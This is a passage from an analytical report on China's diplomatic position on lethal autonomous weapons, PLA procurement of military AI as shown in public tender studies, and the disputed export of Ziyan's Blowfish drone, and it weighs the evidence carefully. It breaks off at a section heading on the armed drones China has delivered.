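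China's position has hardly changed since. In its 2024 reply to the UN, China referred back to the five characteristics and offered to keep discussing them. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, found that China still required all five together through the 2025 sessions. But China now attaches a condition to its support for a treaty. In a 2024 statement it supported one "when conditions are ripe", and at the UN in October 2025 it again asked for agreement on definitions and scope first. Meng Xiangqing repeated the condition in Singapore in May 2026.

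### China's own reasons

China says it opposes a broader ban because autonomy is harmful only at some steps in a weapon's operation. In 2022 it argued that a weapon does not necessarily become indiscriminate when some of its steps are automated, whether observing, working out what it is seeing, deciding or acting. It said a general ban could therefore weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully. The same paper called lethal autonomous weapons "a tool to maintain national security" as well as a humanitarian concern. A machine with all five features of the weapons China would ban could hardly be such a tool, so even Chinese diplomats seem to use the term for a much larger class of weapons. They were also open about China's interest in these weapons.

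China also says that states must agree on definitions before they negotiate. This is reasonable in principle, but definitions settle most of the outcome, and where decisions require consensus, a state that insists on agreeing them first can hold up everything else. In its reply to the United Nations, China insisted on the word "lethal", arguing that discussion without it would drift away from humanitarian arms control. Several states replied that lethality depends on how an army uses a weapon, not on its design. Reaching Critical Will had already reported in April 2018 that Switzerland, Ireland, Austria, Sweden and Canada found the word unhelpful.

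Some of China's reasoning points towards stricter rules. China told the UN in 2024 that there was "considerable uncertainty" about whether existing humanitarian law can cope with autonomous weapons, particularly whether such weapons can distinguish military targets from civilians or judge proportionality, the balance between military gain and harm to civilians. By contrast, states that oppose new law usually say that existing law is enough.

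Chinese delegates told researchers in interviews that they did not consider the definition narrow, according to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong. They expected that rapid advances could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. The poster still concluded that the law would not apply to anything anyone would have tried to build. The delegates' fear explains why the definition requires that no human be involved, but not why a weapon must also kill indiscriminately and evolve beyond its design to be banned.

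### Declarations and votes

China has also had to respond to texts that it did not write. The table sets its choices beside those of the United States.

| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul | Stayed out | Endorsed |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions, Lima | Agreed | Agreed |
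| November 2025 | UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Against |
| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Stayed out | Stayed out |
| October 2026 | UN resolution calling for negotiations | Abstained | Against |
| November 2026 | Two-year CCW mandate for an instrument | Did not block | Did not block |

In 2023 the Netherlands began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), whose declarations are not binding. China joined the first declaration. Reuters reported from The Hague in February 2023 that more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, had signed the call to action. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a later Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times, reports that China joined neither the 2023 nor the 2024 text. It seems to have confused the two summits, since it calls both documents a "blueprint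 for action", which was the name of the 2024 Seoul text.

China accepted a general appeal for responsible use, then declined the next two texts, which were more detailed. The A Coruña declaration contained 20 principles, including clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". It is unclear from China's absence which principle it disliked, if any, though a military that does not publish its procurement budget might not want to share information. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed. Some delegations hesitated because of tension between Washington and its European allies, and Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in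 a "prisoner's dilemma", the position of the wary state in the payoff table.

States can hide their positions less easily in the UN General Assembly than in the CCW, because the Assembly decides by majority and each state's vote is visible. Its resolutions cannot create a treaty by themselves. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution that called for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China was among nine states that abstained, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. A year earlier, 156 states had voted in favour, with China abstaining and the United States and Russia opposed.

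China's abstention on the 2025 resolution is hard to reconcile with its support for a treaty. Its explanation is the warning it gave the UN in 2024, that a "hasty attempt to start over again" in other forums could undo what the expert group had achieved. That would justify voting against a rival process, but it is a weaker reason to abstain on the 2025 resolution, which, as Mako describes it, built on the expert group's work and urged states to finish the elements of an instrument before the CCW's next review conference. China's other condition, that states first agree on definitions, explains the abstention better.

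That conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and stalled within hours because Russia objected to the European Union and civil society groups taking part as observers. Washington had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaign groups wanted binding rules within a year. Early on Saturday, the parties reached a compromise that gives the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol. Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed chance to start negotiating a binding treaty.

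The decision needed consensus, so China must at least have refrained from objecting. Russia and the United States must have done the same, so this is weak evidence of Chinese enthusiasm. The compromise also fits what China has long asked for, because it keeps the work in the CCW, preserves every party's veto, and lets the parties debate definitions before they decide whether the result will bind them.

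### Talks with Washington

Multilateral talks have produced no limit on military AI that China and the United States both accept as binding, and bilateral talks began badly. Allen, who went from CNAS to the Pentagon's AI centre, has testified that in 2021 American defence officials tried to discuss the risks of military AI in their regular talks with the PLA and that the Chinese side declined. This is an American official's account of a closed meeting, but he was involved in the Pentagon's AI policy at the time and, unlike the Track II dialogues, his account concerns the PLA itself.

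China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without issuing a joint statement. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry each published the point, which makes it hard for either government to deny.

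This is one of the few specific limits on military AI that Xi has personally endorsed, but it is modest. The leaders signed no treaty and provided for no inspections, and neither would have wanted to leave the launch decision to a machine. China's system in particular does not allow for software that could use nuclear weapons without the Party's leader. The United States had still wanted the assurance, and that May a State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly urged China and Russia to give one.

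The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves out much of what worries nuclear planners. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision, which would seem to include the systems used to warn a president of incoming missiles. A leader who personally ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would still be complying with the Lima statement. The statement also does not address China's fear that American AI could find its missiles, because searching for missiles is not a decision to use nuclear weapons.

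### Ambiguity and open refusal

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China has maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" on autonomous weapons, and its positions fit that description. China supports a ban on using these weapons but not on producing them, a treaty once conditions are ripe, and human control without a specified minimum. This lets its diplomats side with the states that want a ban while the PLA remains free to build nearly anything. Kania suggested in 2018 that one purpose might be to put pressure on the United States and other militaries whose publics are more sensitive to the issue. She also pointed out that the PLA treats international law partly as a weapon for constraining an opponent and denying it legitimacy.

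The US position is clearer than China's and, on paper, more permissive. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), submitted to the expert group, says Pentagon policy reflected "a deliberate decision to permit" weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". That policy requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase no more precise than China's "human control". The United States has since voted against UN resolutions on which China abstained, and it went into the November 2026 conference asking for a non-binding instrument. The recallable drone would be lawful under either country's approach.

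China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons is not evidence that it is unusually keen on them, since the United States refuses binding rules outright and so has kept at least as much freedom to build them. But China's ambiguity makes it harder for others to hold it to anything. Even if the United States is wrong about autonomous weapons, foreign governments know what it will not sign, whereas China's supporters and critics can both find support for their views in the same working paper.

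If each country regulates its acceptable weapons in its own way, the main safeguard is that country's legal review of new weapons. China must carry out such reviews as a party to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but Mako notes that China, like the other major powers, reveals very little about them. Outsiders relying on Chinese self-restraint therefore cannot check whether a drone that China calls acceptable would stop when told to.

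China could have to answer some of these questions by 2028 under the new CCW mandate. A draft instrument will need a definition, and China will have to say whether it would accept a ban on lethal weapons that operate without human control even if they choose their targets carefully and do not learn. Accepting would mean giving up weapons it might want, while insisting on all five features would keep the ban as narrow as it was in 2018.

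## What the Chinese military buys

Purchases cost the PLA money, so they are a better guide to its priorities than speeches or the texts China's diplomats have accepted, which leave it free to build almost any weapon it might want. PLA units advertise many of their purchases online, and researchers at Georgetown's CSET have collected these notices for three studies, published in 2021, 2025 and 2026. The notices show that the PLA wants AI to find targets, advise commanders and manipulate opinion. They are much weaker evidence of what it has received and whether any of it works.

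### How the PLA advertises its purchases

The PLA's procurement website publishes about 25,000 notices a day, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an October 2025 analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Very few concern AI. The goods listed in 2020 ranged from toilet seats and ball bearings to finished combat drones.

One purchase can produce several notices. A unit may announce that it plans to buy something and then publish a request for proposals, describing the product and inviting bids. Once it has chosen a supplier, it publishes an award notice with the winner's name, usually the price, and up to three of the bidders. It can also skip the competition and pick a supplier directly. A request shows what a unit wants and an award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it, but neither shows that the product arrived.

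The PLA withholds the details of many procurement notices. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) gathered 66,207 records from 2020 for *Harnessed Lightning*, the first of the CSET studies. Of these, 49,913 were public, 14,024 confidential and 2,270 secret. The researchers had little more than titles for the confidential and secret records, about a quarter of the total. The biggest programmes are probably missing, since the PLA has usually bought major weapons directly from state-owned arms makers without open competition.

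The PLA is secretive, yet it publishes requests for technology such as satellite tracking and deepfake software. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) suggests that it does so to reach commercial companies outside the traditional arms industry. Companies have a reason to bid because winning a public tender may later bring invitations to contracts that the PLA never advertises, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Public notices are therefore better evidence of the PLA's dealings with newcomers than of its main weapons programmes.

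### The contracts of 2020

Fedasiuk and colleagues focused on contract awards to learn what the PLA was already buying. Their records ran from 30 March to 1 December 2020 and included 18,354 public awards for equipment. They searched the titles for 14 terms such as "intelligent", "autonomous" and "unmanned", and found 523 contracts. They removed 180 irrelevant ones by hand, because a search for "learning", for example, also turns up military education. The remaining 343 contracts made up 1.9 percent of the public awards.

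| Purpose | Contracts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% | "Drone swarm targets" for the army, $900,000 |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | 18% | Software that processes texts in several languages |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% | An "intelligent" packaging system for bullets |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% | Software that groups opinions found online |
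| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% | A control simulation for a naval aviation school |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% | A decision model for battalion and company commanders |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% | Detection of targets at sea with deep learning |
| Other | 41 | 12% | A study of typical military uses of AI |

The researchers used a broad definition of AI. They counted ready-made drones, automatic weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, and they found it hard to tell a drone that flies itself from one with a pilot on the ground. The categories also depended on their judgement. When they repeated the sorting with Elicit, an AI research assistant, its labels matched theirs for half of the contracts, and for 62 percent after one of the researchers revised some labels.

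Command software and target recognition bear most directly on human control, and together they accounted for only 29 contracts. Fedasiuk and colleagues thought the most important command projects were probably secret. The few they could examine in detail seemed meant to help people make decisions, not to replace them. They were more worried about target recognition, because a weapon that picks its own targets has to recognize them first. Their evidence on this came mostly from research papers by military laboratories, which showed growing interest in the subject. They concluded that the PLA "may yet develop" weapons that find and attack people on their own, but this was a forecast based on research, not a finding that the PLA had ordered such weapons.

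The contracts were small. The 205 that listed a price ranged from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform for managing drone data. They averaged $240,000 and totaled about $49 million.

From this, Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They assumed that AI's share of the PLA's equipment budget, about $86 billion, was the same as its share of contracts, 1.9 percent. That is doubtful, because the budget also pays for ships and aircraft. If the average purchase costs much more than $240,000, AI's share of the money is below 1.9 percent. They called their estimate a floor because it leaves out secret projects and much research, and the true figure may be higher. But contracts with known prices account for only about 3 percent of the estimate, so it is an extrapolation, not a measured minimum.

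### Who won the contracts of 2023 and 2024

The second study, by McFaul and colleagues, examined the sellers, using 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. Of the 3,789 organizations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract, and only 338 won two or more. The researchers sorted those 338 into three groups: companies that report state ownership, research institutions, and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. In the table, the number of state-owned companies and their contract total were calculated from the study's other figures.

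| Group | Organizations | Contracts | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The nontraditional vendors made up 72 percent of the organizations and won nearly half of the contracts in this group. State-owned companies made up 12 percent but received nearly two-thirds of the money. Universities and institutes made up the other 16 percent. About a quarter of the notices did not include a price, so the shares of money are less certain than the shares of contracts.

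Eleven of the 15 organizations that won the most contracts were traditional suppliers, either state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the arms industry. One of them, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of radars and military electronics, won 90 contracts. Most of the nontraditional vendors were small, and two-thirds had been founded after 2010. One of these, Sichuan Tengden, has sold the PLA a combat drone, the TB-001, in one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system.

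Nontraditional vendors can still have ties to the state. The researchers relied on companies' own disclosures and assumed that many have undisclosed ties. The most successful vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It used to belong to iFlytek, a speech recognition company that took part in state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek sold its shares in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the new owners. The PLA hired iFlytek Digital for projects including a speech translation system and an "auxiliary decision-support system".

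Universities without a military reputation also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15. Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates misleading virtual targets for drones, perhaps to test how easily their targeting systems can be fooled. Tsinghua also houses the centre whose scholars discuss limits on military AI with Brookings. Those scholars may be sincere, and may not know about the contracts. Tsinghua's double role supports the explanation that different people make the statements and do the buying, although here they work for the same institution.

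Awards became more frequent during the period. McFaul and colleagues lacked some notices from the first four months of 2023, so they compared May to December in both years. The number of awards rose from 1,039 to 1,249, or by 20 percent (they give 16, apparently a slip), and their total value rose from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. This is a fairly modest increase for an army whose leaders describe AI as the next stage of warfare, though the figures cover only purchases that the PLA chose to publish.

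### What the PLA asked for

Award notices tend to be brief, so in the third study Probasco and colleagues used the requests for proposals that come before them. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years and read a large part of them by hand. They looked for systems that gather information, pass it on and turn it into decisions or targets. They left most requests for drones, robots, satellites and computer chips to later reports.

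Many requests concerned AI decision support systems, which analyse data and propose options to a commander. Some were for strategic use. One unit wanted software to predict the "future direction" of certain kinds of events, and others wanted to forecast unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. Closer to the battlefield, a unit asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA has a special reason to want such help because it doubts its officers' judgement.

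The strategic systems could be dangerous even if they never control a weapon. If an American president moved a carrier away from Taiwan to calm a crisis, software trained on past news might classify the move as preparation for an attack, and a hurried commander might believe it. Probasco and colleagues worry about this kind of misreading and recommend talks with Beijing about how both militaries use such software. Meng Xiangqing complained in Singapore about the growing role of large AI models in wartime decisions, although the Chinese military had been asking companies for them.

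The PLA also prioritized finding ships and submarines. It asked for software to combine reports from several kinds of sensor and follow ships on the surface, and for algorithms to pick out submarines from underwater sound. It also wanted forecasts of temperature and salinity, which affect how sound travels in water, and a "global underwater marine environment dynamic analysis system" that would use satellite data. This information would be useful to oceanographers as well as navies. The PLA has an obvious military use for it because American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan.

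American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its position and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. Some came close to the attack itself, such as requests to help torpedoes home in on a target and missiles tell a target from its background. Overall, though, the PLA mostly wanted software that finds targets for people to attack. This is less reassuring because the study left out drones, where a machine is most likely to make the final choice.

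The PLA's space requests are at odds with China's official position that it "always advocates the peaceful use of outer space" and opposes weapons there. Probasco and colleagues found several requests for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit and orientation, and for ways to watch satellites in high orbits from lower ones. The PLA also asked for AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communication signals. The researchers read these requests as support for warnings that China is preparing to attack satellites.

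The tracking requests are weak evidence for that. They were shorter than most, and the researchers could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object that a sensor observes. Every country with satellites needs to know where other satellites are, if only to avoid collisions. The request to interfere with satellite signals is stronger evidence, although jamming a satellite is not the same as putting a weapon in orbit. The best evidence against China's stated position is that it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007, before any of these documents were written.

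The deepfake requests are harder to interpret as innocent. One unit wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, pictures and text in at least ten languages into a searchable "fake sample library". Operators could then swap the faces or heads of people in a video and generate artificial scenes with sound. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. To defend itself, the PLA also asked for a detection system with four separate models and three sets of test data. In 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed deepfakes and "cognitive warfare" as his top worries about AI. By then the PLA had been trying to buy the same techniques for at least two years. Chen may well be sincere, since anyone who knows what their own side is preparing has reason to fear that others are doing the same.

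Other requests were for tools to monitor people, possibly including the PLA's own soldiers. One unit wanted to screen the online activity of thousands of people for gambling, gaming and the use of censorship-evading software. Another wanted to recover deleted data from phones and check payment records for signs of gambling. The notices do not make clear whom the units meant to monitor, but Probasco and colleagues think insider threats are one likely reason for the requests. If so, some of the PLA's AI budget pays for keeping the army obedient, which is what Chinese leaders mean by control according to the fourth explanation.

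The budgets were mostly small, and many buyers wanted the finished product within three to six months, which is too little money and time to develop a missile. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons and concluded that the PLA was ordering prototypes, trying many ideas cheaply and expecting a good number to fail. The orders don't show how closely Beijing directs them. Thousands of small orders from separate units look more like officers solving their own problems than like a single plan, but a general instruction from above to adopt AI would produce the same pattern.

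### DeepSeek and American chips

Some of the newest tenders ask for a specific product. In October 2025 Reuters published an investigation of tenders, patents and research papers, which found about a dozen tenders that year in which PLA-linked organizations asked for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, according to Taiwan News (2025). The Jamestown Foundation counted "dozens" over roughly six months, probably because it searched a different set of notices. Even the higher count is tiny for a website that publishes 25,000 notices a day, though a unit can use DeepSeek without naming it in a tender.

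In a report that The Jerusalem Post reprinted, Reuters also described a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs, look for threats and clear explosives. Reuters could not confirm that anyone had delivered the dogs, and China's defence ministry and DeepSeek did not answer its questions (DroneXL, 2025). The finished product in the report was a military vehicle that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented at its own launch in February 2025. The vehicle runs on DeepSeek's software and can drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour, according to NDTV's reprint, *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*.

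DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a contractor can install one on a military computer without asking the company. A tender that names DeepSeek therefore does not show that the company helped the PLA. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services. That may be true, but it would need other evidence. According to the Jamestown Foundation, private companies won most of the contracts for tools built on DeepSeek. One of the largest winners, 100 Trust, advertises Chinese-made parts and uses mainly Huawei processors.

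*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026) describes what the PLA wanted such models to do. In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek system that would translate, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province requested a training ground for cyber operations with functions called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another request linked DeepSeek to propaganda and "psychological attack".

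The PLA has also tried to buy and rent American chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which the United States does not allow companies to sell to China. The laboratory wanted to use them with DeepSeek and Alibaba models to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures. In July 2024 the PLA sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick counted hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. They could not estimate how much of it the PLA uses, and many of the notices required Chinese technology.

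Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. According to Tom's Hardware, a company spokesman later told the New York Times that advanced AI systems use at least 100,000 chips, so the numbers in the documents were minuscule. That is a fair point about training a leading model from scratch, but the PLA doesn't need to do that because it can download DeepSeek's. Running a model of the size the laboratory named takes only a few chips, so 16 would be plenty.

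WireScreen, a firm that investigates Chinese companies, reached similar conclusions from its own search of procurement records. It found the A100 chip, which Washington barred from sale to China in 2022, in 177 records. American controls had caused failed tenders and shortages but had not cut off the supply. John Costello, a former White House cyber official who wrote the study, found that sellers often hid American chips inside servers described as Chinese. If so, the rule that a product must be Chinese does not reliably show whether its chips are Chinese.

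McFaul and Bresnick published their chip evidence in the week that a U.S. House committee took up bills on chip exports. They argue for tighter controls, so they had reason to pick the most striking documents. The requests still show that PLA units want American chips, but they don't show whether the PLA depends on those chips or would use the resulting systems first in a crisis.

### What procurement notices can prove

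The three studies do not form a series, because each used a different set of documents and the first sorted them differently from the other two.

| | Fedasiuk and colleagues | McFaul and colleagues | Probasco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Contract awards | Contract awards | Requests for proposals |
| Period | April–November 2020 | 2023–2024, with a gap in early 2023 | 2023–2024 |
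| AI-related | 343 | 2,857 | More than 9,000 |
| Sorting | 14 keywords, then people | Hundreds of keywords and a language model, with people settling disagreements | The same method |

The researchers found about 43 AI contracts a month in 2020 and about 119 a month in 2023 and 2024. The PLA's purchases very probably increased, but the size of the increase can't be measured from these counts, because the later team searched for many more words and used a definition wide enough to include data processing and any hardware that might support AI. The earlier records also contained thousands of contracts placed by state-owned arms makers, which are less common in the later ones.

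The 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards cover the same two years, but their ratio is not a success rate, because one purchase may appear first as an announcement of intent and then as a tender, and the PLA may classify the result or never publish it.

The use of a language model makes the totals even less certain. In the two later studies, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, judge whether each document concerned AI, and people reviewed the cases in which the model and the keywords disagreed. A mistake made by both would usually have gone unnoticed, and the keywords included words as common as "data", "server" and "analysis", so some of the 9,000 requests are probably for ordinary computing. The individual examples are more reliable, because Probasco and colleagues checked the translations they used against the Chinese originals.

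Outsiders cannot check those examples. Probasco and colleagues do not identify the documents they quote, because the notices are no longer online and the researchers consider them sensitive, though they invite readers with questions to contact them. The 2025 study, by contrast, gives the Chinese titles of many contracts. Reuters and WireScreen independently found similar requests, so there is little reason to suspect that the quotations are invented. But readers cannot tell whether the quoted requests are typical, since researchers who read thousands of notices will tend to quote the most striking ones, such as those about deepfakes.

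The largest gap in the public notices is secret work. If the PLA were building a weapon that chose its own human targets, the contract would almost certainly be classified, so the lack of a public notice does not rule one out. A request also does not prove that the PLA has the capability. Probasco and colleagues do not know whether any of the requested systems worked or reached a unit. Fedasiuk and colleagues went too far in treating awards as a sign of capability, because a company can win a contract and deliver something useless.

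The notices are good evidence that the PLA wants these tools, because many units have requested the same kinds for years. Intelligentization is therefore more than a slogan. The notices don't show why the PLA wants the tools, though. In the payoff table, the wary state and the ambitious state both arm, and both would publish requests like these.

### Whether the tenders ask for caution

The conditions the PLA attaches to its purchases could be more revealing than the products. If Chinese leaders mean what they say about human control, it should eventually affect what the PLA orders. A tender could set a maximum error rate, require a company to prove that its software works when an enemy tries to deceive it, or require that a person approve each attack.

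The studies contain some evidence that the PLA is paying to find out how AI can fail. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to build a module that analyses uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, together with an environment for verifying it. Northwestern Polytechnical University received almost $700,000 for the "design and verification" of an algorithm that the notice does not describe. Another contract was for a way to measure how well a drone's sensors perform.

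Some buyers also set exact accuracy standards. Requests for face recognition cameras at military bases required fewer than one wrong capture in 10 million and up to 97 percent accuracy on faces seen from the side. Probasco and colleagues quote no comparable figure for software that identifies ships, vehicles or people as targets. They also quote no request that requires a person to approve an attack, though most decision support systems are meant to advise an officer, who can presumably still say no.

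The lack of quoted safety clauses is not strong evidence of recklessness, because the researchers were looking for capabilities and had no particular reason to quote such clauses. The PLA may put its safety requirements in general standards that apply to every contract, or in attachments that only bidders receive. DeepSeek's supporters at PLA institutes have called in their papers for strict verification and human authority over the model, so some of the people who advise on purchases are at least familiar with these safeguards.

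Researchers could settle part of the question with documents they already have. McFaul and colleagues searched for terms including "human in the loop", "explainability" and "traceability", but did not report how often each one appeared. Counting them would take little work. Comparing requests for targeting software with requests for office software would be more useful, since a military that worried about machines choosing targets should demand human approval more often for targeting software.

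An ambitious state would test its weapons as carefully as a cautious one, because any army wants software that works. A safety requirement would therefore be better evidence of restraint if it made a weapon less useful in battle, such as a rule that attack drones must break off whenever they lose contact with their operator. The studies quote no tender with such a requirement.

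## What China exports

Procurement notices rarely show whether a product worked. Exports should be easier to judge, because foreign armed forces fly the aircraft in public and sometimes crash them. But the sale of a small helicopter drone to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which brought exports into this debate, is one of the hardest to confirm.

### The Blowfish A2

In his 2019 report for CNAS, Allen wrote that Chinese firms were exporting armed drones with a good deal of autonomy. His example was the Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram helicopter drone from Ziyan. He reported that Ziyan had sold it to the UAE and was said to be negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. He dated those talks to November 2019, but his report came out that February and his footnote cites a news story of 9 November 2018, so the year is evidently a mistake.

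*China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft* (Ehret, 2018), an AFP report from the Zhuhai air show, covers an armed drone made by Ziyan. Wu Xiaozhen, the company's head of overseas projects, told Ehret that customers could have it fitted with an AK-47, a machine gun or another weapon. The report says that Abu Dhabi was already a customer and that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were in discussions. Ehret presumably got this information from Wu, who was there to sell the drone. The report gives no quantities, prices or delivery dates, and it does not mention autonomy.

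That claim came from Ziyan's website. Allen also quoted the site's statement that the Blowfish "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including precision strikes. Allen's evidence about both the customer and the product therefore came from the seller.

In November 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, seemed to support the claim. He told a conference that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including the ability to carry out deadly attacks on chosen targets, according to the transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He named no company or buyer. He mentioned the Middle East in the previous sentence of his speech, which was about the Chinese government's exports of advanced military drones.

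Esper's speech closely follows Allen's report. Both discuss Chinese drone exports to the Middle East, then the stealth drones that China planned to sell next, then manufacturers selling autonomous drones. Both also quote Xi on marching "in the front ranks" and describe China's interest in cheap unmanned submarines. Esper may have had his own intelligence, but the resemblance suggests that his speechwriters worked from Allen's text. If so, the speech does not independently confirm Allen's claims.

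Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) strengthened the claim by combining Esper's two sentences into one, which said that China was now exporting to the Middle East drones advertised as having lethal autonomy. It gave Ziyan's Blowfish A3 as an example. FlightGlobal found it unclear which aircraft Esper meant, and Breaking Defense (2019) noted that he had stressed the word "advertised". Kania thought in 2020 that Esper may have meant a Ziyan drone. In another speech, reported by US Indo-Pacific Command, Esper was again careful to refer to what the manufacturers "claim" their drones can do.

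Published lists of arms transfers do not show whether the UAE bought the Blowfish. *Uninhabited Middle East* (2026), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), lists selected drone purchases by Gulf states from 2010 to 2025, including other light drones but not the Blowfish. The campaign group Drone Wars UK counts only larger aircraft. SIPRI's annual summary gives totals for each country and does not list individual small drones.

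*ZIYAN Secures 10-Year Strategic Partnership for Middle East Operations* (Hannam, 2026) reports that at an Abu Dhabi exhibition in January 2026, Ziyan gave a local firm, AxisNova Technology, a ten-year contract to support the Blowfish series across the Middle East. Ziyan would probably not need such a contract unless it had drones in the region or expected to sell some there. But the article names no military customer, and *UMEX 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that around the time of the show the UAE's defence ministry ordered 168 unmanned helicopters from the Emirati group EDGE. A Blowfish sale to the UAE is plausible, but the public evidence for it is still a remark made at a trade stand.

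### What "autonomous" can mean in a brochure

Ziyan's website listed three kinds of mission in awkward English. "Fixed-point timing detection" probably means looking at a given spot at set times, and "fixed-range reconnaissance" means patrolling a set area. A drone can do both with satellite navigation and a flight plan. Only the third, "targeted precision strikes", involves a weapon, and it is unclear from the phrase who picks the target.

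If an operator marks a truck on a drone's video feed, and the drone then flies closer, keeps the truck centred and aims its gun before the operator fires, a salesman could honestly call most of that process autonomous. But under the Red Cross's definition, the drone would be an autonomous weapon only if it found and shot the truck without the operator's approval, for example after being told to look for trucks within an area of five square kilometres.

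Many weapons fall between remote control and full autonomy. Israel's Hero loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive on a target, can lock on to an object and follow it, according to IISS. If an enemy jams the radio after the operator has chosen the target, such a weapon can still finish the attack. An observer on the ground who sees it strike without a working link to its operator might wrongly conclude that it chose the target itself.

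Chinese descriptions of drones have also often used "intelligent" and "autonomous" for modest capabilities. Kania quotes the designer of the GJ-1, the air force's version of the exported Wing Loong drone, describing the aircraft as "highly intelligent". His example was that it could land by itself when something unexpected happened.

A convincing demonstration of autonomous attack would place several vehicles on a range, some of them decoys, with none marked by the operator. The drone would have to find the right one and fire with its link to the operator switched off. An operating manual would also help if it listed the kinds of target the software recognises and explained who authorises the weapon's use. Wreckage would help too, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the same hardware can have several uses. IISS cites a report that an Iranian-made Shahed drone in 2025 carried an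 Nvidia module for processing images on board. Such a module can recognise a truck, but it can also help a drone navigate by landmarks when satellite signals fail.

The best-known report of an autonomous attack concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya wrote that forces there had used it and that it was programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. The panel did not establish that it had killed anyone while working that way. The Blowfish has no comparable public record.

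### The armed drones China has delivered

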